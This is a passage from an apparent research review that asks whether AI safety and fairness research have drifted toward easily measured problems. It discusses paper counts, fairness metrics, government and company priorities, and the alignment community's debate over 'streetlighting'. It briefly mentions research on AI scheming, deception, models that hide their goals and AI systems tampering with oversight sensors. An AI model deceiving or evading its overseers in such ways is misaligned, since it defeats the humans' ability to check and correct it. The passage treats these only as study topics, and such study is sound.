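Silva and Oduro point out that the dangers safety researchers talk about most in public hardly appear in their conference papers. They counted 28 papers on four such topics, or 1.3 percent of safety research. In the three-conference count, the same four topics have 101 papers, or 4.3 percent:

| Topic | Silva and Oduro | Three-conference count |
|---|---|---|
| Control (limiting the damage a system can do even if it works against its overseers) | 2 | 9 |
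| Scheming and deception | 14 | 34 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 11 | 55 |
| Biological risks | 1 | 3 |
| All safety papers | 2,182 | 2,328 |

The gap exists partly because the three-conference count includes 2026, which accounts for 43 percent of its safety papers, and several of these topics are new. In that count, work on scheming and on dangerous capabilities grew from essentially nothing.

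The difference in years probably explains only part of the gap, though. If both teams had sorted papers identically, at most 28 of the 101 could be from 2020 to 2025. Only nine safety papers appeared in 2019, so at least 64 would have to be from 2026. These topics would then have jumped from at most about 2 percent of safety papers to more than 6 percent in a single year. That is possible, but differences in sorting probably explain part of the gap too. Silva and Oduro had a separate category for tests of harmfulness and trustworthiness, with 91 papers. The other team didn't, and may have put some such papers under dangerous capabilities.

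The share of safety papers on catastrophic risks also depends on which conferences are counted. Silva and Oduro included language conferences and a general AI conference, AAAI. If safety papers at those conferences are more often about everyday chatbot behaviour, including them would lower the share.

Both percentages also depend on counting only four topics. Theorists would add agent foundations, and many researchers would add scalable oversight. Including these two raises Silva and Oduro's share to about 8 percent. Some people also study interpretability to catch models that hide their goals, but neither team classified papers by motive. The 1.3 percent figure is therefore only the share of papers with certain labels, and it probably understates how much of the work is aimed at catastrophic risk.

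### Automated metrics

Silva and Oduro report that 93.8 percent of safety papers used automated metrics such as benchmark scores, compared with 68.5 percent of ethics papers. They give a single figure for all six years, so it can't show whether safety researchers drifted toward what they can measure.

The figure implies that about 135 papers didn't use automated metrics. Only 34 safety papers appeared in 2020, so the share that year could have been anything from zero to 100 percent. The figure mostly describes the field as it is now, because 85 percent of the safety papers are from 2024 and 2025.

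A comparison with ordinary machine-learning papers would be useful, since researchers tend to report scores there too. If about 94 percent of those papers also use automated metrics, the habit comes from the conferences rather than from safety research in particular. Using a metric also doesn't make a topic a side issue. Theorists would still consider deception central, for example, even if researchers scored how often a model deceives its overseers.

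Silva and Oduro's other figures on evidence are more worrying. About 1 percent of safety papers studied people, 0.8 percent used evidence from deployed systems, and 0.4 percent included an audit. Safety researchers often work on proxy tasks, which are useful only if the results carry over to the real goal. Studying real use is one way to check whether they do, but very few papers do this.

### Who wrote the new papers

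For the three-conference count, the team also searched the full text of safety papers for author affiliations and acknowledgements that linked them to a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. In 2019, five of nine safety papers had such a link. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose text the team could retrieve had one, or 16 percent.

The starting figure, five of nine, comes from very few papers, but the decline doesn't depend on it. About 600 of some 2,300 papers from all years had a link, which means roughly a third of those from before 2026 did. The team estimates that its search missed about 10 percent of affiliations, and correcting for that would raise the 2026 share by only a point or two.

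Papers with a link to the established safety community increased 30-fold between 2019 and 2026, while papers without one increased from 4 to 804. The established community therefore didn't shrink, but people outside it wrote about 85 percent of the additional papers. Many of them were probably already researchers working on something else, since Silva and Oduro count 160 safety papers in 2023 and 580 in 2024, and universities can't train new researchers nearly that fast.

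This resembles what happened in nanotechnology, where few of the newcomers had worked on Drexler's machines. A security specialist who starts attacking chatbots hasn't abandoned agent foundations if they never worked on it. But not every author without a link is an outsider to the community's ideas. Some may have read about AI takeover for years while working in ordinary university jobs, and others may have had support from an organisation that wasn't on the list.

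Comparing the topics of papers with and without a link would be more informative. If agent foundations kept its share among the linked papers, newcomers would explain most of the change, but if its share fell just as fast there, the established community must have changed direction too. The team could make this comparison because it labelled every safety paper by topic and searched most of them for links.

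In Roytburg and Miller's study of co-authors, 83 percent of the collaborations in the network stayed within safety or within ethics. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that safety researchers moved into fairness in large numbers, since people who switch fields usually keep some of their old co-authors. But 51 percent of authors with at least two papers had used terms from both fields somewhere in their work. Many researchers have apparently touched on both subjects, even if they seldom work with people from the other field.

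Some of the division also comes from the shape of the co-author network. Roytburg and Miller found that the best-connected 1 percent of authors lay on 58 percent of the shortest co-author chains linking safety to ethics, which they present as a sign that contact between the fields is fragile. But the figure was still 53 percent when they shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random, so most of that concentration would exist in any network where a few people write a lot of papers. A clearer sign of division is that only 16.9 percent of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5 percent when the labels were random.

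The study is limited as evidence about drift because it pools papers from 2020 to 2025, so an author who moved from interpretability to fairness looks the same as one who moved the other way. It also excludes from its network the 78 percent of authors with only one paper. Many of them are probably newcomers, whose choices matter most to the critics' argument.

### Harms that hardly anyone studies

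In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard argue that both safety and ethics researchers overlook what chatbots may do to their users' minds. They searched the titles and abstracts of about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025 for terms related to thinking and mental health, and found ten papers. Two of these were about addiction, and none was about deskilling, the loss of abilities that people stop practising.

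A keyword search misses papers that use other words, but it's unlikely to have missed hundreds. The result is evidence of neglect rather than drift, because these topics never had a large share of the research. It still helps test the streetlight effect, since Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest that researchers prefer harms that are easy to identify. A tester can spot a violent or sexual reply by reading it, but has to follow a person over many conversations to see an addiction develop.

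Chalkidis and Søgaard's own data fit this only partly. The topics with the most papers were discrimination and hate speech, and what they call information hazards, mainly falsehoods and misinformation. They say falsehoods are often hard to identify because people dispute the facts and someone has to check them, yet falsehoods attracted far more work than violent or sexual content. They also mention regulation and commercial interest, which explain the interest in falsehoods better. A company will lose customers if its chatbot makes things up, but may gain revenue if users can't stop talking to it. They say their list of causes rests heavily on their own perception.

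### Work that never reached a conference

Companies publish a lot of their safety work in technical reports and in the documents that accompany new models. Chalkidis and Søgaard also ran a keyword search on such documents from 2022 to 2025, covering seven families of models, including GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek. Discrimination and hate speech appeared from the beginning. Cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons got more attention in the last two years. This suggests that company work moved toward some catastrophic risks. Silva and Oduro's count, which has only one paper on biological risk, would barely show this change. However, a keyword search doesn't distinguish serious tests from passing mentions.

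Two other reviews looked at companies' research papers. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published from January 2022 to July 2024. There were few or none on three approaches:

- safety by design
- multi-agent safety, which deals with the risks when AI systems interact with each other
- model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately give a dangerous trait such as deception so that they can study it

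According to the review, companies were unlikely to gain much more incentive to do this work. Papers on model organisms are also rare at conferences, with three in Silva and Oduro's count and five in the other.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) compared papers from companies and universities. After adjusting for how many authors came from each, it found that safety and reliability made up 16 percent of company papers and 12 percent of academic ones. Among papers on testing and evaluation, only about 15 to 35 percent dealt in any depth with what happens after a system is released, which is about when ethics researchers think the real harm begins.

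Theoretical work is harder to count. Juric and colleagues noted that researchers shared many of their interesting ideas only in blog posts and comments, and that MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, had decided for security reasons not to publish most of its work. MIRI was a leading centre for agent foundations, so the count of six papers in 2020 surely far understates the work being done on the subject. The same may be true of the eight papers in 2025. Without a count of the unpublished work, nobody can say whether agent foundations as a whole grew or shrank.

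Conference reviewers may also make the field look more focused on measurable work than it is. A theorist can post a half-finished argument on a forum but would have trouble getting it into ICML. If safety researchers began sending their experiments to conferences and kept their arguments for the forums, the conference record would fill up with experiments even if nobody changed what they worked on.

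Including blog posts helps only somewhat. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* covers blog posts, papers and company output. Its compilers also tried to include early-stage ideas that are hard to summarise, but they admit that they mostly failed and ended up with "legible work on legible problems", meaning work that someone could already write a paper about. They also left out private documents, where some theorists circulate their ideas before posting them anywhere.

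## Fairness and bias research: a side issue, or a field with the same problem

Fairness and safety papers both multiplied at the big AI conferences between 2020 and 2025, yet people in each field accuse the other of distracting from the real problem. Both accusations depend on guesses about what researchers would otherwise have worked on. Fairness researchers also criticize their own field for preferring questions that are easy to score, and theorists make a similar criticism of AI safety.

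### Two arguments about distraction

Some safety researchers think bias is a lesser problem that absorbs effort because people can measure it now. Few have written the argument out in full, but it needs four premises:

1. Losing control of advanced AI would be much worse than bias.
2. Researchers can measure bias in today's systems, so the topic attracts people who need results.
3. Many of those people would otherwise have worked on keeping control of advanced AI.
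4. What they learn about bias won't help anyone keep control.

In public, safety researchers mostly argue that losing control of AI would be worse than bias. Silva and Oduro quote Geoffrey Hinton, who called the replacement of humans by smarter machines a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. They also quote Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, as saying that once we are all extinct, other issues "cease to even matter". Someone could agree with both men and still doubt that bias research takes anything away from safety research, because a statistician who audits hiring software might otherwise have worked in advertising, not AI safety.

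Some complaints are about terminology and reputation rather than lost research effort. In Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, Yudkowsky guesses that people who study AI bias are broadening the terms for work against extinction in order to kill that work. Christiano worried that companies would use alignment methods to make chatbots extremely cautious and inoffensive, and that people frustrated by these chatbots would turn against alignment itself.

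Stephen Casper, a safety researcher, shared Christiano's worry but argued that work on present harms also helps to prevent catastrophes. He wrote that laws against discriminatory AI would define harms and establish ways to seek redress, and that the resulting bureaucracy could also delay the release of dangerous systems. He also thought safety researchers had lost potential allies by dismissing such work. He argues from examples, some more convincing than others. A legal definition of discrimination, for instance, would be little use against a system that hides its goals.

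Ethics researchers make the opposite argument, which also has four premises:

1. Money, skilled people and political attention are limited.
2. Warnings about extinction draw them toward systems that don't exist yet.
3. Without those warnings, more of them would go to the harms that AI is doing now.
4. Those harms are well documented and fall mostly on people with little power, so they should come first.

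Roytburg and Miller call the result "deferred justice", because fair treatment has to wait until somebody deals with a speculative danger. The editors of *Nature* took a similar view in 2023, asking for "serious discussion about actual risks, and action to contain them" (quoted in *Big bang, low bar*).

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed the argument from the popular press. In their version, talk of extinction attracts investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer discussion toward the future, and leads politicians to write laws for future systems. For each claimed effect, they asked whether it was happening, whether talk of extinction had caused it, and whether it took anything away from work on present harms.

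Swoboda and colleagues found little support for most of these links. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they thought the success of ChatGPT was a simpler explanation than warnings about extinction. As for laws, California's governor signed bills on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. They accept that there may be some trade-offs. For example, removing biased material from training data might do nothing to prevent an AI takeover.

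One of the co-authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, so the paper isn't a neutral source. Some of its evidence is also out of date. It cites President Biden's executive order on AI, which covered bias and fraud, as a sign that politicians still cared about present harms, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

### Is there a fixed pool of attention?

Both arguments assume that one topic can grow only at the other's expense. Fairness and safety papers have both increased, so the total wasn't fixed, but this doesn't rule out distraction. Suppose a funder splits $10 million equally between safety and ethics, and later has $30 million and gives $20 million of it to safety. The ethics budget has doubled to $10 million, but ethics researchers could still complain that they would have had $15 million under the old split.

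Some safety researchers deny that anyone has to choose between working on present problems and working on advanced AI. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, write that research on advanced AI can help with present problems too. But they also argue that short-term problems may matter less over time, and that a safe superintelligence could solve the other threats to humanity. Anyone who believes that has a strong reason to assign additional researchers to safety.

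In the best-known test, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short lead text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated the dangers of AI.

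In the first study, the headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. They also raised the ratings for immediate harms by 0.18 points, whereas distraction would have lowered them. In the third study, the increase for immediate harms was smaller and was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests.

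Only the second study gave any hint that reading about extinction distracts people from immediate harms. People who had read about it rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed significance after the correction. In the third and largest study, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction and could easily have been chance. Across all groups in that study, people thought immediate harms were more likely than catastrophic ones.

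*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* treats this as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". That goes too far, because Hoes and Gilardi measured public concern, not research effort. Their rating scales also let people give both dangers the top score, but a university with one job to fill has to choose one person. And the participants read only a few headlines, whereas a graduate student might hear about extinction from colleagues every week for years.

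There is less evidence about funding. Swoboda and colleagues cite signs that foundations kept funding ethics organisations after warnings about extinction became prominent in 2023, and that public interest in AI ethics held steady or grew. For example, in 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years. Nobody knows how much the foundation would have given if public debate had been only about bias.

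A better test would follow individual researchers. Ethics researchers would have a case if many people who worked on fairness before 2022 moved to safety when large donations arrived that year, and safety researchers would have one if new PhD students who had planned to study control studied bias instead.

### How fairness became a maths problem

Engineers often complain that ethics research is too vague to use, because calls for justice or inclusivity are hard to turn into changes to a model. Roytburg and Miller call this the "Scoping Argument". It is hard to reconcile with the complaint that bias research grows because bias is easy to measure. Both complaints can be right only if they are about different work, and the measurable part of ethics is mostly the statistical study of fairness.

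In 2016, ProPublica reported on court software that predicted which defendants would be arrested again. It found that among people in one Florida county who were not arrested again, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white ones to have been labeled high-risk. The company that sold the software replied that a high score meant about the same chance of a new arrest for both groups. ProPublica and the company were using different definitions of fairness.

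ProPublica complained about the software's error rates. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people who don't reoffend whom the software flags, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of people who do reoffend whom it misses. A tool has equal error rates if both rates are the same for every group. The company based its defence on positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged people who go on to reoffend. A tool has equal predictive value if that share is the same for every group.

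The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017) that these figures are tied together. If p is the base rate, meaning the share of a group that reoffends, then

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The formula follows from counting people. The software correctly flags a share p × (1 − FNR) of the group. For each correct flag, it makes (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. The false positive rate is the share wrongly flagged divided by the share who don't reoffend, 1 − p.

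Take two groups of 1,000 people, with base rates of 0.5 and 0.3. In both groups, a flag is right 70 percent of the time and the software misses 30 percent of those who reoffend:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Correct flags | 350 | 210 |
| Wrong flags | 150 | 90 |
| People who don't reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 13% |

A person in group A who would not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be flagged as one in the other group, even though flags are right 70 percent of the time in both. The developer could lower group A's false positive rate to 13 percent and keep flags right 70 percent of the time, but the software would then miss 70 percent of those in group A who reoffend. If it kept missing only 30 percent, flags would have to be right 84 percent of the time in group A, compared with 70 percent in the other group. As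 long as the base rates differ, nobody can make all three figures equal across the groups, unless the software never flags anyone wrongly or misses everyone who reoffends.

This discovery showed that ProPublica and the company could both have their numbers right, and that better engineering wouldn't remove the conflict, so somebody has to decide which error matters more. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan had proved a similar result for risk scores in 2016.

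It also gave researchers a convenient problem. Anyone with a table of people's outcomes and their race or sex could compute the gap between groups and publish a method that reduced it. They could do this without asking whether courts should detain people before trial because of a prediction, or whether defendants had any chance to challenge it.

The formula also uses whatever base rates are in the data. Suppose that 600 people in each group commit a new offence, but police catch 500 of them in group A and only 300 in group B. The records would match the table, although the groups behave identically. The difference would come entirely from policing, and some of the "false positives" would be people who reoffended without being caught. A developer could spend years balancing the error rates without addressing that injustice.

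### Fairness researchers criticise their own field

Andrew Selbst and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, argued that fairness researchers usually defined the problem too narrowly. For example, researchers might make a risk score fair without asking how judges use it. If judges follow a high score for one group and ignore it for another, detentions can still be unfair. The paper described five such traps, including assuming that a tool built for one setting will work in another and failing to consider that the best solution might not involve technology. Several members of the group were computer scientists who worked on fairness, so the criticism came partly from within the field.

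In *Retiring Adult* (2021), Frances Ding and colleagues criticised Adult, a dataset from a 1994 US census survey on which hundreds of fairness papers had tested their methods. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Only about 12 percent of Black people and 11 percent of women in the data earned that much. A program could therefore be about 88 percent accurate for Black people by predicting that none of them did.

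Ding and colleagues rebuilt the dataset from the original census sources and found that a method's measured unfairness could change a great deal with the income threshold, so a researcher who picked another threshold might have reached a different conclusion about which method was fairest. Banks and employers don't need to know who earned $50,000 in 1994, but using Adult saved researchers from collecting data and made their results easy to compare with earlier ones. Geneticists' attachment to familiar genes is similar. Ding and colleagues also published larger census datasets with more recent data, but these were still tables about people the researchers would never meet.

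Abeba Birhane and colleagues (2022) made a broader complaint in *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics*. They read four years of papers from FAccT and another leading ethics conference. For each paper, they recorded whether it dealt with concrete uses of AI or people's experiences, and whether it named the groups that AI harmed. They thought most of the papers had good aims, but that their treatment of marginalised groups was shallow. For example, a paper might analyse "group A" and "group B" without examining what had happened to either.

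More recent work suggests that researchers kept this habit when they began studying chatbots. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Angelina Wang and colleagues (2025) wrote that fairness research had conventionally treated people of different groups identically because this was mathematically convenient. But the correct answer sometimes depends on the group. For example, US law on compulsory military service treats men and women differently. Wang and colleagues tested ten language models and found that existing methods for reducing bias could make the models worse at recognising such cases. Their remedy was another benchmark, with 16,000 questions, so even researchers who criticise convenient measures may need a benchmark to make their case.

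In Silva and Oduro's count, 78 percent of ethics abstracts mention harm to people or society, so most ethics researchers at least say whom or what they are worried about. But only 254 of all the conference papers they sorted focus on race. Even if all 254 were fairness papers, they would make up only about 15 percent of fairness research, though many of the other fairness papers may properly concern sex, language or disability. Of the race-focused papers, 55 percent appeared at three ethics conferences that published 2.5 percent of all the papers.

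These figures can't show whether the field improved after 2022, because Birhane and colleagues read whole papers and asked different questions. Silva and Oduro also warn that naming a group does not necessarily help it.

Fairness research therefore has much the same problem that theorists see in AI safety, though in a milder form. Safety theorists have no superintelligence to check their measures against, but fairness researchers can visit a court or interview people who were denied a loan. If they don't, it is because the work is slow or hard to publish.

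### Governments drop the subject

When the British government set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, it said the institute would study risks ranging from bias and misinformation to the loss of human control. On 14 February 2025, the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute would prioritize dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

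In the United States, Trump replaced Biden's order with one that called for AI free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". In March 2025, *Wired* reported that the US AI Safety Institute had sent its outside partners a new agreement that no longer mentioned AI safety, responsible AI or AI fairness, and had asked them to work on reducing ideological bias. In June the government renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

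The US also cut support for the research itself. In April 2025 the National Science Foundation began cancelling grants on diversity and misinformation. That month Trump told agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules, which let people challenge a practice that hurts one group more than another, even unintentionally. Those rules had given employers and lenders a legal reason to run the kind of statistical tests that fairness researchers develop.

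This was agenda drift as this report uses the term, but politics caused it, and it moved money away from a highly measurable topic. Neither government was responding to a discovery that bias had become rarer or that the tests didn't work. Bias was as easy to measure in March 2025 as in January, and the field hadn't suddenly grown. The new American interest in ideological bias shows that officials were willing to have bias measured if they could choose which kind.

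The British case fits the ethics researchers' argument fairly well. A single institute has a limited staff, and it kept working on catastrophic misuse while dropping bias. The American case doesn't fit, because the agreement dropped both safety and fairness. If the two subjects were competing for a fixed pool of labour, one of them should have gained. *Alignment and safety, part one*, an opinion piece, argues that the Trump administration and technology interests had attacked AI safety by associating it with "wokeness", and that early work on racial and gender bias in language models made this easier. If that's right, safety suffered from its association with fairness research, which is closer to what Christiano feared than to competition for labour.

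### Companies study other things

Company research moved away from bias before these political changes. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* covers 1,178 safety and reliability papers written at five AI companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. It found that company research increasingly concentrated on training and testing models before release, while attention to bias declined. Universities had come to do most of the research on ethics and bias.

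The study's two explanations are commercial incentives and an "ideology" of existential risk, but it doesn't test either. Their predictions differ somewhat. Companies guided mainly by money should still study present-day faults that drive customers away, whereas companies where fear of extinction had pushed everyday problems aside should neglect those faults too.

The study's keyword counts somewhat support the commercial explanation. About 1.6 percent of the companies' papers on generative AI dealt with accuracy, including hallucinations and coding errors, compared with 0.8 percent of university papers. For misinformation and related abuses such as spam and phishing, the figures were 0.5 percent for companies and 1.5 percent for universities. Companies have a commercial reason to study accuracy because it matters to their customers, whereas phishing emails mostly harm other people.

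These shares come from very few papers, though. After adjusting for authorship, companies published only 24 papers on accuracy and 8 on misinformation. They also published relatively little on medicine and finance, where they hope to find many customers, so commercial interest doesn't fully explain which topics they publish on.

Published papers also don't show everything that companies study. The study found signs that companies published less in 2024 than in 2023. The fall was particularly steep at Google DeepMind, which may be keeping results from competitors. Companies may also avoid publishing evidence of bias in their own products because it could help someone sue them. A company that kept its bias research internal would look the same in these data as one that had stopped doing it.

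Companies' own rules show the same pattern as their papers. Leading developers publish frameworks listing the dangerous abilities that would trigger extra safeguards. According to Silva and Oduro, most of these frameworks cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control but have no trigger for discrimination. NVIDIA and Cohere are exceptions, and NVIDIA's framework sends cases of unlawful discrimination at scale to an ethics committee. Fear of catastrophe clearly shaped what these documents cover, so the ideological explanation can't be dismissed. But it may also cost a company less to promise to watch for bioweapons than to promise to stop selling a product that treats Black customers worse.

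Comparing companies could help separate the two explanations. Anthropic's founders have long worried about catastrophic risks, while Meta's leaders have mostly played down the danger of extinction. If attention to bias fell as fast at Meta as at Anthropic, commerce would be the better explanation. Testing this would take a larger collection of papers, because the study's sample contains only 64 from Meta after adjusting for authorship, and those cover all aspects of generative AI.

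Universities offer a cleaner test of whether politics affects how much fairness research gets done. Fairness held its share of conference papers through 2025, but researchers had started much of that work before the American grant cuts. If the lost grants matter, fairness papers from American universities should decline in the following years relative to those from Europe and Canada, where fairness is just as easy to measure.

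## What alignment researchers say about their own field

Alignment researchers have long argued about whether their field has drifted, and in which direction. John Wentworth, a theorist, made the best-known complaint in December 2024 in *The Field of AI Alignment*. He thought most of his colleagues were choosing easy problems over important ones, and he tried to explain how this had happened.

### Wentworth's argument

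His explanation has four main premises:

1. People who work on the hard problems have nothing to show for it, so they give up or lose their funding.
2. People who work on easy problems produce results, so they carry on and funders keep paying them.
3. AI companies adopt the theories of safety that let them go on building.
4. Newcomers who come across a hard problem see no way to start on it, so they turn to an easier one.

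Wentworth imagines two new researchers, Alice and Bob. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when people can't check its answers. She learns why the problem is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to governance. Bob studies debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. He gets some small results and keeps working on alignment, even though Alice may understand it better.

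Wentworth supports the premise about companies by imagining a chief executive called Sam, who wants to win the race to build human-level AI but needs a safety strategy. Sam consults Eliezer and Paul, who clearly stand for Yudkowsky and Christiano. Eliezer's theory rules out racing, but Paul's sometimes permits it if Sam interprets it loosely, so Sam's company adopts a version of Paul's. Ngo makes a similar claim about real companies in *What just happened?*, where he argues that "pragmatic alignment" research helped the three leading developers push ahead in the name of safety. Companies also have a more innocent reason to favour experiments, since they already have the models and the engineers, and a theory that suits a company may still be true.

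The fourth premise is about Carol, who realises that an AI system might tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. She wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without relying on those sensors. Within seconds, she sees no way to start and goes back to something easier. She may later justify this by saying that her work will help with near-term systems, which can then solve the harder problem. More often, Wentworth thinks, she doesn't ask whether her work helps, because her friends treat it as useful.

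In the comments on *The Field of AI Alignment*, one reader doubted that researchers really avoid the hard problems, since they earn respect by pointing out new difficulties. Another replied that they absolutely do, and that five years earlier people had openly said the real problems were too difficult and they needed to eat and have friends. A third had met 100 to 200 people in AI safety over two years and thought the vast majority did comfortable, tractable work.

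A junior researcher gave more direct evidence, saying they had spent too long trying to produce papers and would have stopped sooner if short-term grants hadn't required visible progress. This supports the premises about funding better than the one about Carol, because the researcher was knowingly responding to the grants.

Wentworth says he takes it for granted that most of the field works on easy problems rather than important ones, because rebutting every researcher's justification would take hundreds of pages. He refers readers who disagree to his own earlier essays and one by Nate Soares.

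### Problems that nobody is attacking

In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), Soares went through about a dozen research plans and asked whether each would deal with the failure he expects, in which a system's abilities suddenly generalise but its alignment doesn't.

One plan is to train AI systems to be truthful, so that people could ask them whether they are plotting anything. Soares objects that this helps only if the systems stay truthful when their abilities jump, and that nobody knows how to make any goal persist through such a jump. He would consider it an enormous advance to build a system that reliably kept making as much diamond as possible, even though diamond is far easier to define than truth.

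Another plan is to train a second system to read out what the first one has learned. Soares compares this to scanning animals' brains throughout evolution. The scanner might work well up to the early primates, then fail when their descendants began to think about abstract mathematics.

He was less critical of interpretability, though he thought researchers were not ambitious enough. He also praised Wentworth's research on whether different minds arrive at the same basic concepts, because success would solve a large part of the problem. But he imagined Wentworth admitting that he now spends most of his time on something else.

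Soares was pleasantly surprised by how many of the plans had some bearing on the hard problem, but he still thought that most of the field's working hours went elsewhere. He considered the problem only normally hard, yet predicted "death by problem not assailed".

Soares presents his verdicts as opinions. He wrote most of the dialogues himself, showed only a few to the people concerned, and warned that he had probably misrepresented some of them. His verdicts also depend on his expectation of a sudden jump. Someone who expects gradual change could conclude from the same list that most of the plans address the real problem. Soares adds that he doesn't expect much more warning than people already have, so experiments on today's models are unlikely to settle the disagreement.

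In 2025 Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has written about AI risk for many years, distinguished legible safety problems from illegible ones. A problem is legible if company leaders and politicians can recognise and understand it. They probably won't allow the release of a system while such a problem remains unsolved, but they may well allow it if they don't understand any of the remaining problems. Dai therefore thinks that solving legible problems can do harm by bringing the release forward.

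Suppose that researchers need four years to solve a legible problem and six to solve an illegible one, and that a company will release its system as soon as the legible one is solved. The system is then in use for two years before anyone solves the illegible problem. If more researchers work on the legible problem and solve it in two years, this dangerous period grows to four years.

Wentworth argues that work on easy problems is mostly wasted, while Dai argues that it can make things worse. But Dai's argument holds only if companies would delay release until the legible problems were solved. If they would release the system anyway, solving those problems just makes it safer. Dai also wants people to make illegible problems legible, and building a test that demonstrates the danger is one good way to do that. Some of the measurable work that critics dislike may therefore be what he is asking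 for.

### In defence of tractable problems

Thomas Kwa, another AI safety researcher, replied that much of what Wentworth called streetlighting was a sensible way to choose problems, because an important problem is a poor choice if nobody can make progress on it. Kwa thought choosing by tractability became harmful only when researchers couldn't also choose by relevance.

He also pointed out that theorists disagree about what the hard problems are. Christiano, for example, once answered Yudkowsky's list with 27 disagreements. Most people must therefore be wrong about the core problem, and a researcher who refuses to switch could spend years on the wrong one. Kwa guessed that this kind of stubbornness had harmed alignment research as much as streetlighting had. His example was decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, which he thought had once taken up about 30 percent of researchers'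 time, though he asked readers to correct the figure. He believed MIRI had concentrated on it partly because it was the easiest of several necessary problems to hire for. If so, the theorists were partly streetlighting too, when the field was still tiny.

Kwa's other reply was that researchers have to turn a hard problem into a well-defined question before they can work on it. Saying that nobody knows what is going on inside a neural network describes a gap in knowledge, but it doesn't give a researcher a specific task. This makes Carol's excuses look more reasonable, because making a simplifying assumption and trying an easier version first are standard techniques, though the full version still needs solving eventually.

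Mathematicians can sometimes prove that solving an easier problem would also solve the original one. In 1986 Ken Ribet showed that Fermat's Last Theorem would follow from a conjecture about certain curves, and Andrew Wiles then spent years proving the part of the conjecture he needed. Alignment researchers have no such proof, so they have to judge whether a result on today's models will carry over to later ones. Wentworth's test is whether the work would still be relevant after people had solved the rest of the problem and several things had changed unpredictably. He thinks most attempts to align systems like today's clearly fail this test.

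Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, agreed with Wentworth that most of this work was basically streetlighting. But he thought it was unfair to conclude that the whole field had gone astray, because most work in any field is poor and a few people still make progress. He compared alignment with research on making AI more capable, where specialists in language insisted for years that neural networks were learning only surface patterns. Papers that now look crucial, such as the one on how performance improves with scale, went almost unnoticed when they came out.

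Wentworth replied that the amount of poor work bothered him less than its popularity. Gao answered that the popular ideas in capabilities research had been the wrong ones for a long time too. That is a reasonable answer to the claim that alignment is in unusually bad shape.

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on agent foundations, suggested another reason why theory had declined. MIRI had created and promoted the agent foundations programme, then more or less declared defeat, and many people concluded that any similar approach was doomed. This could have driven researchers away from theory even if they had no preference for measurable work and the field hadn't grown.

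By January 2026, several readers had reviewed the post. Kwa gave it a score of −4. He accepted that AI companies have an incentive to believe alignment is easy, but thought that 80 percent of the post amounted to a complaint that the average researcher's taste differed from Wentworth's. Another reviewer gave it +4 and found the account of people like Carol insightful, but thought that researchers could do great work by following their curiosity and that defining alignment as a field that solves one big problem was somewhat counterproductive. If alignment is instead a science of how minds work, it may have no founding problem to drift away from.

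### A dispute about recruits

Wentworth blamed recruitment above all. He thought most newcomers were ordinary science and engineering undergraduates who came through effective altruism student clubs. He argued that people needed roughly the technical knowledge of a physicist a few years past a doctorate to see how to start on the hard problems. He had met such people at ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory, and they didn't seem to turn away from hard problems as Carol did.

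This claim is easy to check, unlike most of his argument. Ryan Kidd helps run MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors. He said that only about 20 percent of participants in its last four or so rounds had been undergraduates. About half of those it accepted were working professionals. In the latest round, personal recommendations were the largest source of applicants, and student groups were the sixth largest.

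MATS is only one programme, and some of its professionals may have first heard about alignment in a student club years earlier. Still, Kidd's figures suggest the claim is wrong for a major route into the field. Kwa also noted that dozens of people with doctorates in physics or machine learning already worked on alignment, and that Wentworth presumably thought most of them were streetlighting too. If Wentworth is right about them, technical skill isn't enough to prevent streetlighting, which further weakens his explanation.

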